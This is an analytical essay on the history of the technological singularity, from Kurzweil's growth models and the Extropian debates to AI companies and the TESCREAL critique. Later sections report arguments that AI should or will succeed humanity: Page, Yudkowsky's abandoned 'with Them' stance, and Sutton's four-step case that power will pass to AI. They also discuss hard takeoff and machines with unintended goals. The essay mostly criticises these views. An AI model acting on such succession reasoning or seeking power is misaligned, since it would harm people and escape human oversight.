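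Kurzweil is probably right that physics sets no early limit on computing power. He puts the ultimate capacity of a two-pound computer at 10⁴² calculations a second, against 10¹⁶ for a human brain. A machine that matched the brain today could therefore double in power every year for 86 years before it reached the limit.

### Finite growth and infinite growth

Kurzweil supports his law with a simple model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

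*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million billion after fifty. It remains finite in every year.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computers to the model, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to *V* multiplied by spending, which produces double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. His printed solution is wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential. It implies that computing power per dollar doubled about every fourteen months in 2000 and will double about every eight months in 2045. Even this curve is finite at every date, and nothing special happens to it in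 2045.

Compare a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own square:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*², starting from *x* = 1, has the solution *x* = 1/(1 − *t*).

At *t* = 0.5, *x* is 2. It reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and at *t* = 1 it is infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

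Small changes to Kurzweil's assumptions are enough to produce a mathematical singularity. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil describes an exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought the model too pessimistic. Moravec pointed out that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If one invention halves the computation that a task needs and another doubles the computation that a chip performs, together they make the chip four times as useful. Computing power would then grow exponentially with knowledge, and both would become infinite at a finite date.

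The two men agreed that this went too far, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But much weaker assumptions have the same result. If computing power grows as *W*^1.1, where *W* is knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate equal to computing power, then knowledge that starts at 1 becomes infinite after ten units of time. With an exponent of 1.01, it takes a hundred. The infinity disappears only if the exponent is 1 or less. Nobody can measure the relation between knowledge and computing power that precisely, so we can't use the model to predict which kind of growth to expect. Infinite computing is physically impossible in any case, so a hyperbolic equation would have to stop holding before the time when it predicts infinity.

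Kurzweil says in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates will "remain finite" and will seem infinite only to people who have not enhanced themselves. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about the 2005 book, he calls the word "singularity" "a metaphor borrowed from physics" for an event that is hard to see beyond. His singularity is a period of very rapid change, and whether it counts as a break depends on how fast the observer can think.

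Critics sometimes miss that exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, supposes that this series continues and argues that it soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the last, the intervals would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, the next two intervals would last about four and a half years and three and a half. The intervals keep shrinking, but too slowly to add up to a finite total. Bess's more general point, that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, does not depend on this series.

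### Six epochs

Kurzweil places the singularity in a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** DNA records the results of evolution's experiments.
3. **Brains.** Animals detect patterns, and humans eventually build mental models of the world.
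4. **Technology.** People put information into machines.
5. **Merger.** Human intelligence combines with the technology that it created. The singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

Each epoch uses the methods of the previous one to create something faster. Kurzweil says the brains of the most advanced mammals grew by about a cubic inch every hundred thousand years, whereas computers double in capacity roughly every year. On this view, leaving biology behind is the next step in a process billions of years old, and is no more a break with human nature than the evolution of brains was a break with DNA.

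Kurzweil plots major events by how long ago they happened and how long it took for the next one to occur, to show that the process has always accelerated. When both scales are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. He also drew the chart from fifteen different lists of important events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points still fell close to a straight line.

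However, the line on the chart implies hyperbolic growth that should have reached its singularity in about 2005. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event on the chart came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before the book came out, and the web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the next event came about halfway to the present. If this pattern always held, infinitely many events would have to occur before the chart was drawn.

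A better explanation is that people remember recent events in more detail. An encyclopaedist of 1900 would probably have listed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone separately, but covered whole millennia of the Stone Age in one line. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias if all fifteen authors looked back from about the same date. Change has surely become faster since the Stone Age, but the chart is poor evidence for a smooth law that covers both cells and computers.

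### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil had settled on his two famous dates, 2029 and 2045, by 2002. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power by about 2010, and thousand-dollar computers to do so by 2020. He thought scientists would have working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He expected machines to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s, and he had bet on 2029. He set the singularity at 2045 because he expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

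This reasoning doesn't explain why the singularity should happen in 2045 in particular. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that it is unclear why a billionfold advantage should mark the singularity, or why the changes Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not already be "profound and disruptive." A thousandfold advantage would presumably be disruptive enough, and at one doubling a year it would come twenty years sooner.

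*The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps the dates but changes the predictions attached to them. A review that Picciano reposted in *New Book* quotes the book's forecast that by 2029 AI will be "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human." This goes far beyond predicting that AI will hold a convincing conversation by 2029, which the reviewer thought might now be conservative. As of December 2026, the new forecast has three years left.

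Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has come to focus more on human enhancement. Asked in 2005 whether the merger of people and machines was the singularity, he answered, "No, that's just the precursor", although he gave the merger a larger part in other descriptions. Penguin's summary of *The Singularity is Nearer* defines the singularity as the point at which people can connect their brains directly to AI and so increase their intelligence a millionfold. Under that definition, an event that left humans behind would not count as the singularity.

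### Joining the machines

The merger depends on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. Kurzweil expects people to inject or swallow billions of them. The nanobots would travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with neurons without surgery, and link them to one another and to outside computers. The sequel predicts that in the 2030s nanobots will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to the cloud.

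Kurzweil expects the machine part of each mind to keep improving while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part begins with one per cent of the brain's power and doubles every year, it overtakes the brain in the seventh year. After seventeen years it is about 1,300 times as powerful as the brain, and the original brain does less than a thousandth of the thinking.

Kurzweil expects people to benefit from the superhuman machines that Vinge feared. Vinge had warned that such machines would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil agrees that unaided people will fall hopelessly behind, but he doesn't think they will stay unaided. In a passage from the sequel, quoted in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he says AI will be "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor. If people could become superhuman themselves, they would have less to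 fear from superhuman machines.

However, his timetable leaves a gap between 2029, when machines are to surpass everyone, and the 2030s at the earliest, when people are to connect their brains to them. Kurzweil also says that a computer that reaches the human level will "necessarily soar past it", and that electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than the brain's. If the nanobots arrived only one year after such a machine, it could have had the equivalent of a million years to think. The merger can protect people from Vinge's worst case only if the machines are friendly before the merger. Asked what would protect us against a "pathological" AI, Kurzweil first answered that it would have to be a more intelligent AI, though he also referred readers to a longer strategy in his book.

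People who decline to merge are in a similar position. Kurzweil thinks that superhuman minds will treat them as a "revered biological legacy" and serve them with a trivial fraction of the minds' power. In an imaginary conversation at the end of his 2005 chapter, a woman called Molly objects that she would be a revered pet, which is not what she had in mind. Kurzweil compares the care she can expect to present efforts to preserve the rain forest, which does not reassure her. He deserves credit for stating the objection well, but his only answer is that the machines will be kind.

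Kurzweil also reassures readers that the future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological." They will descend from human designs, and he defines human beings as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. But this does little to answer what people want to know, which is whether they or their children will be part of that future. A machine civilisation that had exterminated everyone now alive might also descend from human designs and seek to exceed its limits.

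### Whether the same person comes through

For the merger to help anyone now alive, the enhanced mind has to be the same person. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. He notes that the atoms in his body are constantly replaced, yet he remains Ray Kurzweil, much as water rushing past rocks keeps its shape although the water itself is always new. In an excerpt from *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he calls himself a "patternist", someone who regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality.

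Kurzweil knew the main difficulty well. In the 2001 essay, he imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a perfect copy, which claims to be Ray and remembers growing up in Queens. The original and the copy would be two people who share the same pattern, so if the technicians told the original that they no longer needed his old brain, he would hardly agree that he was going to survive.

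Replacing the brain little by little seems safer than copying it and then destroying the original. After each small operation, Kurzweil would still feel like himself, and his friends would agree. But the result would be the same, because a machine would have his pattern and the old brain would be gone. So perhaps gradual replacement is a slow death that nobody notices. On the other hand, ordinary life also replaces the body's matter bit by bit, and nobody mourns that. Kurzweil leaves the question unresolved.

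Merger needs less than copying does. A person who adds nanobots to a living brain still has that brain, so at first nobody has to believe that a pattern can move to a new body. The question returns when the brain dies and the machine part carries on. At that point three things have to be true if the merger is to give her the indefinitely long life that Kurzweil promises:

- A person can survive the loss of her original brain, as long as the change is gradual or the pattern continues.
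- The pattern can grow enormously and still be hers.
- The machine part has experiences, and does not merely behave as if it did.

The second is awkward for a patternist, because enhancement is meant to change the pattern. A mind with a million times its old capacity resembles the original far less than a copy would. Kurzweil can reply that patterns may change gradually, but then his argument rests mostly on the change being gradual, and Vinge's doubt about the vastly expanded mind applies fully.

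Kurzweil concedes that no objective test can show whether another being is conscious. He predicts that machines will be clever enough to persuade people that they are conscious, but admits that this is "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument." For someone deciding whether to let a machine take over most of her mind, what matters is whether the machine would actually be conscious.

### How the forecasts have done

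Kurzweil says that he made 147 predictions in 1999 about the year 2009, and that 86 per cent, or about 126, were correct to within a year. He graded them himself, so the figure depends on how generously he interpreted them. A friendly critic, More, thought in 2009 that Kurzweil's forecasts of specific technological trends had turned out rather well.

Some predictions in the 2001 essay and the 2005 book are easy to check. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. He also expected computers to learn to read by the second decade of the century, and thought people would then have them read the world's literature. By the end of that decade, AI companies were training language models on enormous collections of text.

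Kurzweil's predictions outside computing were much less accurate. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it rose by about two years over the decade. He expected computers to disappear into glasses and clothing by 2010, with images written directly onto the retina. In 2005 he expected that in the 2010s medicine would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He also expected drugs within five to ten years that would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight, and disagreed with the biologist James Watson, who had guessed fifty. In January 2001 he told readers that share prices ought to triple, but by late 2002 American shares had fallen by more than a third.

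These examples are too few to give a percentage, but they show a plausible pattern. Kurzweil did best where he extended a measured trend in computing, and badly where the result also depended on cells, clinical trials or what people chose to buy. The merger he predicts needs both kinds of forecast to come true. The evidence for machines that outthink people is much better than the evidence for billions of robots working safely inside a living brain, and Vinge feared that the first would arrive without the second.

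### More's surges

Max More accepted much of Kurzweil's case but not its timetable. In their 2002 dialogue, he distinguished three ideas of the singularity: a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a runaway advance of machines in which humans have no guaranteed place, and a "surge" into a posthuman era. He expected the surge, in which change would be very fast by historical standards but never infinitely fast, and people would become posthuman in stages, some ahead of others. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that people would achieve very long lives before superhuman intelligence.

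More's main reason was that people and organisations change more slowly than computers. He advised businesses, and had seen expensive customer-management software fail because firms would not reorganise their work or their employees' incentives to suit it. Electronic computers had been around for decades before they had a visible effect on economic growth. He also thought that programming tools were improving only slowly, and that different technologies would advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster." He admitted that he could not model these effects, and guessed that they might delay the transition by two years or twenty.

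Kurzweil replied that people were also adopting new technologies faster, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trend. He was happy to call his singularity a surge, since his curves never become infinite. More's best guess was the middle of the century, so Kurzweil reckoned their estimates were only about five years apart.

Kurzweil's and More's views later seem further apart. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes More's complaint that the singularity is "a little bit too 'singular'", because it assumes that all the technologies take off together. He now expected one surge that might trail off, or perhaps several. This resembles Kurzweil's picture of one S-curve after another, except that More does not assume that the next curve begins as soon as the last one flattens. A thirty-year pause between curves might leave the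 long-run trend intact, but many people who were counting on a singularity in 2045 would die before it came.

More's version also fits Kurzweil's record better, since computing has advanced rapidly while medicine has not. It would still give transhumanists much of what they want, though in pieces and in no guaranteed order. More thought even this would take hard work and some luck, and that a war or an engineered plague could prevent it.

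In Metanexus' *H+*, More wrote that Kurzweil "definitely resists the label" of transhumanist. More gave no reason, but their dialogue suggests that Kurzweil rejects the idea of leaving humanity behind. When More spoke of "the remaining human future", Kurzweil objected that the phrase might encourage people to think that something profound would be lost. He preferred to call the period after the singularity "post biological" rather than "post human". Both men want to end ageing, redesign the body and vastly expand the mind, but More thinks these changes would take us beyond the human, while Kurzweil thinks that going beyond our limits is what makes us human.

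## How did the singularity spread from transhumanist mailing lists to AI companies?

When Max More argued with Kurzweil in 2002, people had been having versions of the same argument for about a decade on a mailing list More had helped set up. More and Tom Bell started a magazine called *Extropy* in California in 1988. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down, and the magazine's topics ranged from artificial intelligence to the economics of transhumanism. They later founded the Extropy Institute, which opened its email list in 1991.

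The Observer's cover story on the Extropians (1995) described a group of them crammed into an apartment in Culver City. They were programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American, who wanted to overcome the limits of biology and move out to the stars. The singularity was only one of their interests. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes one question about what it is and another about when it will occur. Other questions concern cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and E-Prime (a version of English without the verb "to be").

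### From believers to activists

In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Plus did little with the word. According to the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky later asked him for ownership of it to build a movement, and Plus agreed.

Yudkowsky had been trying for some time to separate the singularity from the people who discussed it. *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, by list member Twirlip of Greymist (1996), quotes a message in which Yudkowsky, then seventeen, advised others promoting the singularity to avoid the word "Extropian" unless they needed it, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon."

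Four years later, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a new definition in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He called a singularitarian someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. He also rated levels of commitment with rough percentages, giving 25 per cent for helping when a chance arose, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them.

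Yudkowsky also required singularitarians to be willing to share everyone else's fate. Suppose a woman believes that the first person to upload herself will control the universe, and she wants to be that person and leave everyone else out. She is trying to bring about a singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call her a singularitarian, just as nobody would call a man a libertarian for wanting liberty only for himself.

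Under this definition, a singularitarian does not have to be a transhumanist. Yudkowsky allowed singularitarians to believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as they accepted that it would exterminate them too. The hope that every human being might live and grow without limit appears only among the principles Yudkowsky called "descriptive". Most singularitarians held these principles, but any of them could turn out to be false without affecting the definition.

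Most Singularitarian recruits came from transhumanism. Yudkowsky added an explanatory aside for readers who had not, and Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, advised newcomers to read the Transhumanist FAQ first. The two groups therefore shared many members from the start, although their doctrines were separate.

### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson had already tried to make the Extropians examine the idea more carefully. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September. Hanson also invited Good, Drexler and Moravec, but none of them commented.

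Hanson doubted that smarter minds would keep producing smarter minds ever faster. He argued, as Thorstad later did, that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average intelligence test scores had risen a great deal during the twentieth century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made engineers much more capable, but their design problems had also become harder, so Moore's law had not sped up.

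He also argued from economics that if faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, the economy gets larger but doesn't necessarily grow faster from then on. If cheaper work makes a country 20 per cent richer in one year, its growth may return to 3 per cent the next year, from a higher level. This is a sound objection to anyone who infers runaway growth from a single improvement in speed. It is weaker against Good, who described a series of improvements, each helping to bring about the next.

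Hanson also attacked Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and also have language, mathematics and several sciences of the mind. He saw no reason why someone could not explain a new kind of mind to us, at least in outline. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict, as it usually does, rather than impossible to predict past a certain point. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and he begged Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down discussion.

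More had no doubt that people would eventually build AI with human-level intelligence, but he questioned whether it could then build something smarter. The world already had plenty of minds at that level, he argued, and they had not yet worked out how to do so. One answer is that engineers can copy a program a million times and alter it at will, which they can't do with a human mind. More took speed and numbers into account, but thought they would matter little without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

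He also expected a superintelligence to depend on people and firms that worked more slowly than it did. This was his first argument for the "surge" that he later presented to Kurzweil. He admitted that he might be wrong.

Nick Bostrom divided Vinge's idea into three claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He asked whether a singularity required all three. He objected mainly to the third, because if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not tell which present actions would help and would have no reason to try to make it go well.

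Bostrom thought that some of a superintelligence's behavior could be predicted. It would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would also shape the world to suit its values, so anyone who knew what its makers valued could predict much of what it would do, unless the makers had made a serious mistake in building it. Intelligence alone would not correct such a mistake. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one.

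Unlike Vinge's wall, this argument gives would-be transhumanists something to work on. But it depends on engineers being able to give a machine the values they intend, an assumption Bostrom passed over quickly in 1998. If engineers can't do this, his method of prediction fails too, because nobody could infer the machine's goals from what its makers wanted.

### What Vinge kept

Vinge answered by narrowing his thesis to the claims that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

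He had no decisive argument against Hanson's point about the goldfish. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious work beneath it. Such a being would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

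In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff, beginning in finely distributed computer systems.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the biophysicist Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are becoming a single superorganism. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff.

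In 1993, Vinge favoured amplifying human intelligence as the easier route to the singularity, but he later ranked it below both a machine takeoff and no singularity at all. This was discouraging for transhumanists, since amplification was the route most likely to include people.

Vinge also suggested how to tell whether the first or second outcome was coming. If people kept building large systems with predictable engineering methods, he would bet on no singularity. If they began to use less predictable, more biological methods, then in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easier to describe as animals than as machines. This was a good guess, since deep learning, in which engineers train a neural network instead of writing out its rules, had its breakthrough fourteen years later, in 2012. That is some evidence against his second outcome, though it doesn't show that a hard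 takeoff will follow.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, was only partly satisfied. He accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but saw the speed of change as the central remaining issue. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes an economy with two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things now limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He wrote that historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, whereas Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030.

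Vinge would not make speed part of his definition, and Hanson eventually gave up trying to get a precise one from him. Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. That is a little harsh, because the second claim also concerns how well people could follow those changes. But the claims had become so modest that almost everyone on the list could accept them, including people who expected nothing like the singularity of Vinge's 1993 essay.

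### The singularity in the movement's own texts

In 1998, 22 people wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration*, the movement's best-known statement of principles (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Four of them (More, Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Alexander Chislenko) had also commented in Hanson's debate. Yet none of the eight articles in the version that Humanity+ adopted in 2009 mentions the singularity. Humanity+ is the later name of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998.

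The Declaration covers ageing, suffering, confinement to Earth and the freedom to modify oneself. It mentions "future artificial intellects" only to say that their well-being matters too. It warns that some realistic scenarios would destroy most of what people value, and that "not all change is progress." A transhumanist could agree with all of this without expecting machines to surpass humans.

The current FAQ gives the singularity one question out of more than thirty, the last of seven about particular technologies. *What is Transhumanism?* responds to the possibility that the project might fail by saying, "There is no 'it' that everything hinges on." The FAQ relies more on superintelligence, though, which it counts alongside molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom) as one of the most crucial future technologies. It also says that posthumans might be "completely synthetic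 artificial intelligences", which allows for beneficiaries who were never human.

*The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 collection edited by More and Natasha Vita-More, gives the singularity much more space, about fifty pages in one of its nine parts. That part contains Vinge's essay, a survey by Sandberg of mathematical models, and a chapter titled *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), which reprints eight of the thirteen comments from 1998. The editors treated the singularity as a subject on which transhumanists disagree, keeping the criticisms by Hanson, More and Bostrom but leaving out Yudkowsky's comment, the most enthusiastic of all.

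### What the members believed

Official texts may not reflect what ordinary members think, but two surveys asked about related beliefs. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey predicted that new technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds, a critic of the movement, concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results.

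This reads too much into one word. "Cataclysmic" usually suggests disaster, but some members may have taken it to mean only sudden and enormous. Someone who expects a catastrophe may also join an organisation because it is trying to make one less likely.

*Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports a later survey in which followers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, were asked about the singularity by name. James Hughes, a sociologist, ran the institute and had earlier run the World Transhumanist Association. Almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither.

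Even allowing for rounding, nearly all singularitarians in this audience were also transhumanists, but about a third of transhumanists were indifferent or hostile to singularitarianism. This may partly reflect who reads a transhumanist website. An engineer who wanted to build superintelligence but had no interest in living longer would have had little reason to fill in the form.

The respondents also disagreed on what they were supporting. Only 52 per cent of those who backed singularitarianism expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, as did 31 per cent of those who didn't. Hughes admitted he was not sure what its supporters had in mind. The question about cataclysm is therefore a poor test of belief in the singularity, which is another reason to be careful with the 2008 result.

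Hughes's own camp, the technoprogressives, took rapid change seriously but wanted democratic governments to make it safe and share out its benefits. He thought that some singularitarians dismissed inequality and global warming as irrelevant because they expected superintelligence to solve everything soon. Support for singularitarianism still extended beyond the libertarian right, and in the survey 58 per cent of radical leftists supported it, against 45 per cent of other respondents. Hughes suggested that revolutionaries might find the idea of a sudden rupture familiar.

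### People, parties and money

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence. Within a year he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and the institute started working on how to make one safe. The investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Thiel and Kurzweil helped to start.

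The Summit brought the two movements together socially. *Transcendence* (Sirius and Cornell, 2015) traces the official magazine of Humanity+ to a party at Thiel's San Francisco mansion before one of these conferences, probably in early 2008. R. U. Sirius became the magazine's first editor after a stranger approached him there.

The Summit also helped launch DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel became one of their first investors. Google, which had already hired Kurzweil, bought DeepMind in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donated to Yudkowsky's institute, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

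Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has acknowledged a similar debt. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person), helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky believed that such companies were likely to kill everyone, and the following month he called for governments to shut down large AI training runs. The companies had adopted his belief that superintelligence was possible and important, but rejected his conclusion that nobody yet knew how to build it safely.

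### A gentle singularity and a bootloader

Altman used the mailing lists' vocabulary in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the help AI was already giving AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is an early stage of Good's feedback loop.

But Altman meant something different from Vinge, since he spent much of the essay describing life beyond the horizon. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Each wonder would soon seem routine, and the singularity would happen "bit by bit". This is closer to More's surge, or to the gentle takeoff that Vinge had ranked joint third.

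For this to happen, Altman said, researchers would first have to solve the problem of getting AI to pursue what people really want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His main evidence that the change will be gentle is that it has been gentle so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a later stage when machines do most of the research, because a hard takeoff would also begin uneventfully.

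Altman had been less reassuring in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He guessed that people would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome. His 2025 essay still includes a merger, but it happens slowly, and many people choose to live much as they did before.

Elon Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he said he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. Musk later helped found Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly so that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. He used the bootloader image again in October 2026.

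The bootloader comparison is a prediction about the role people will turn out to have played, and it doesn't imply that the role is good or that people should accept it. Someone who dreads being a bootloader has a strong reason to want enhancement. For Musk, as for Altman in 2017, transhumanism is partly a defence against the singularity, whereas for Kurzweil it had been the singularity's purpose.

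### The view that AI should succeed humanity

Some people in the field welcome machines as humanity's successors. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page held that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about what would happen to humanity, Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species merely because it is his own.

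Yudkowsky had once gone further, warning readers in his comment for Hanson's debate that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than people at discovering what was truly good, so if they exterminated us, they would have reasons we would accept if we were clever enough. He later abandoned this view. A machine can be very good at reaching its goals even if those goals are worthless, as Bostrom had already suggested with his example of park benches.

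Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. He noticed that Yudkowsky presented the singularity as both good and almost inevitable. He remarked that many of the most successful ideologies had paired such claims, which are sometimes true.

A more recent argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable, in four steps:

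1. No government or other body gives humanity a single, agreed view of what should happen.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to enhanced humans, and encouraged people to view this positively. The last step of his argument is the most doubtful. In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen had pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to rule. Sutton could reasonably answer that a few machines that seek power, among many, would be enough, but then the outcome would depend on the machines' goals as well as their intelligence.

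Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Whether it would be good depends on what the successors are like and what becomes of us. Sutton's conclusion also covers two very different futures. If enhanced humans inherit the world, transhumanists may get what they hoped for. If machines inherit it and people die out, the human condition will not have improved, and the result would be one of the existential risks that the Declaration calls for reducing.

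### One ideology or several

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that these ideas and connections belong to a single story. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven movements form a connected set of ideologies, and that these drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism
- extropianism
- singularitarianism
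- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with technology
- rationalism, here the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason better
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society, and they think the later movements continued to rank people by intelligence, as eugenicists had. They argue that the promise of a future utopia distracts from the harm AI companies already do, for example to badly paid data labellers. They would prefer companies to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, which engineers can test for safety.

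The evidence of shared people and money is strong. Max More founded the Extropians and helped write the Transhumanist Declaration. Bostrom commented in Hanson's debate, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and became a leading influence on longtermism. Yudkowsky helped edit the Transhumanist FAQ, redefined singularitarianism and started the rationalist community. Thiel and Tallinn paid for research on superintelligence and invested in companies trying to build it.

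Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, after Gebru and Torres had presented the idea but before they published their paper. They objected that the acronym groups together camps with opposed politics and leaves out a long tradition of people on the left who wanted to use technology to transform human life. They also said that the method of linking people through their associates resembled a conspiracy theory.

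The comparison is unfair to the historical part of the case, since the links are real and the people involved often describe them openly. But the objection about opposed camps is good. Hughes wants states to regulate AI and share out its benefits, while many Extropians wanted the state to leave them alone. A third of the transhumanists in his 2013 survey did not support singularitarianism. Most people who give to malaria-net charities, a favourite cause of effective altruists, don't need an opinion about mind uploading to do so.

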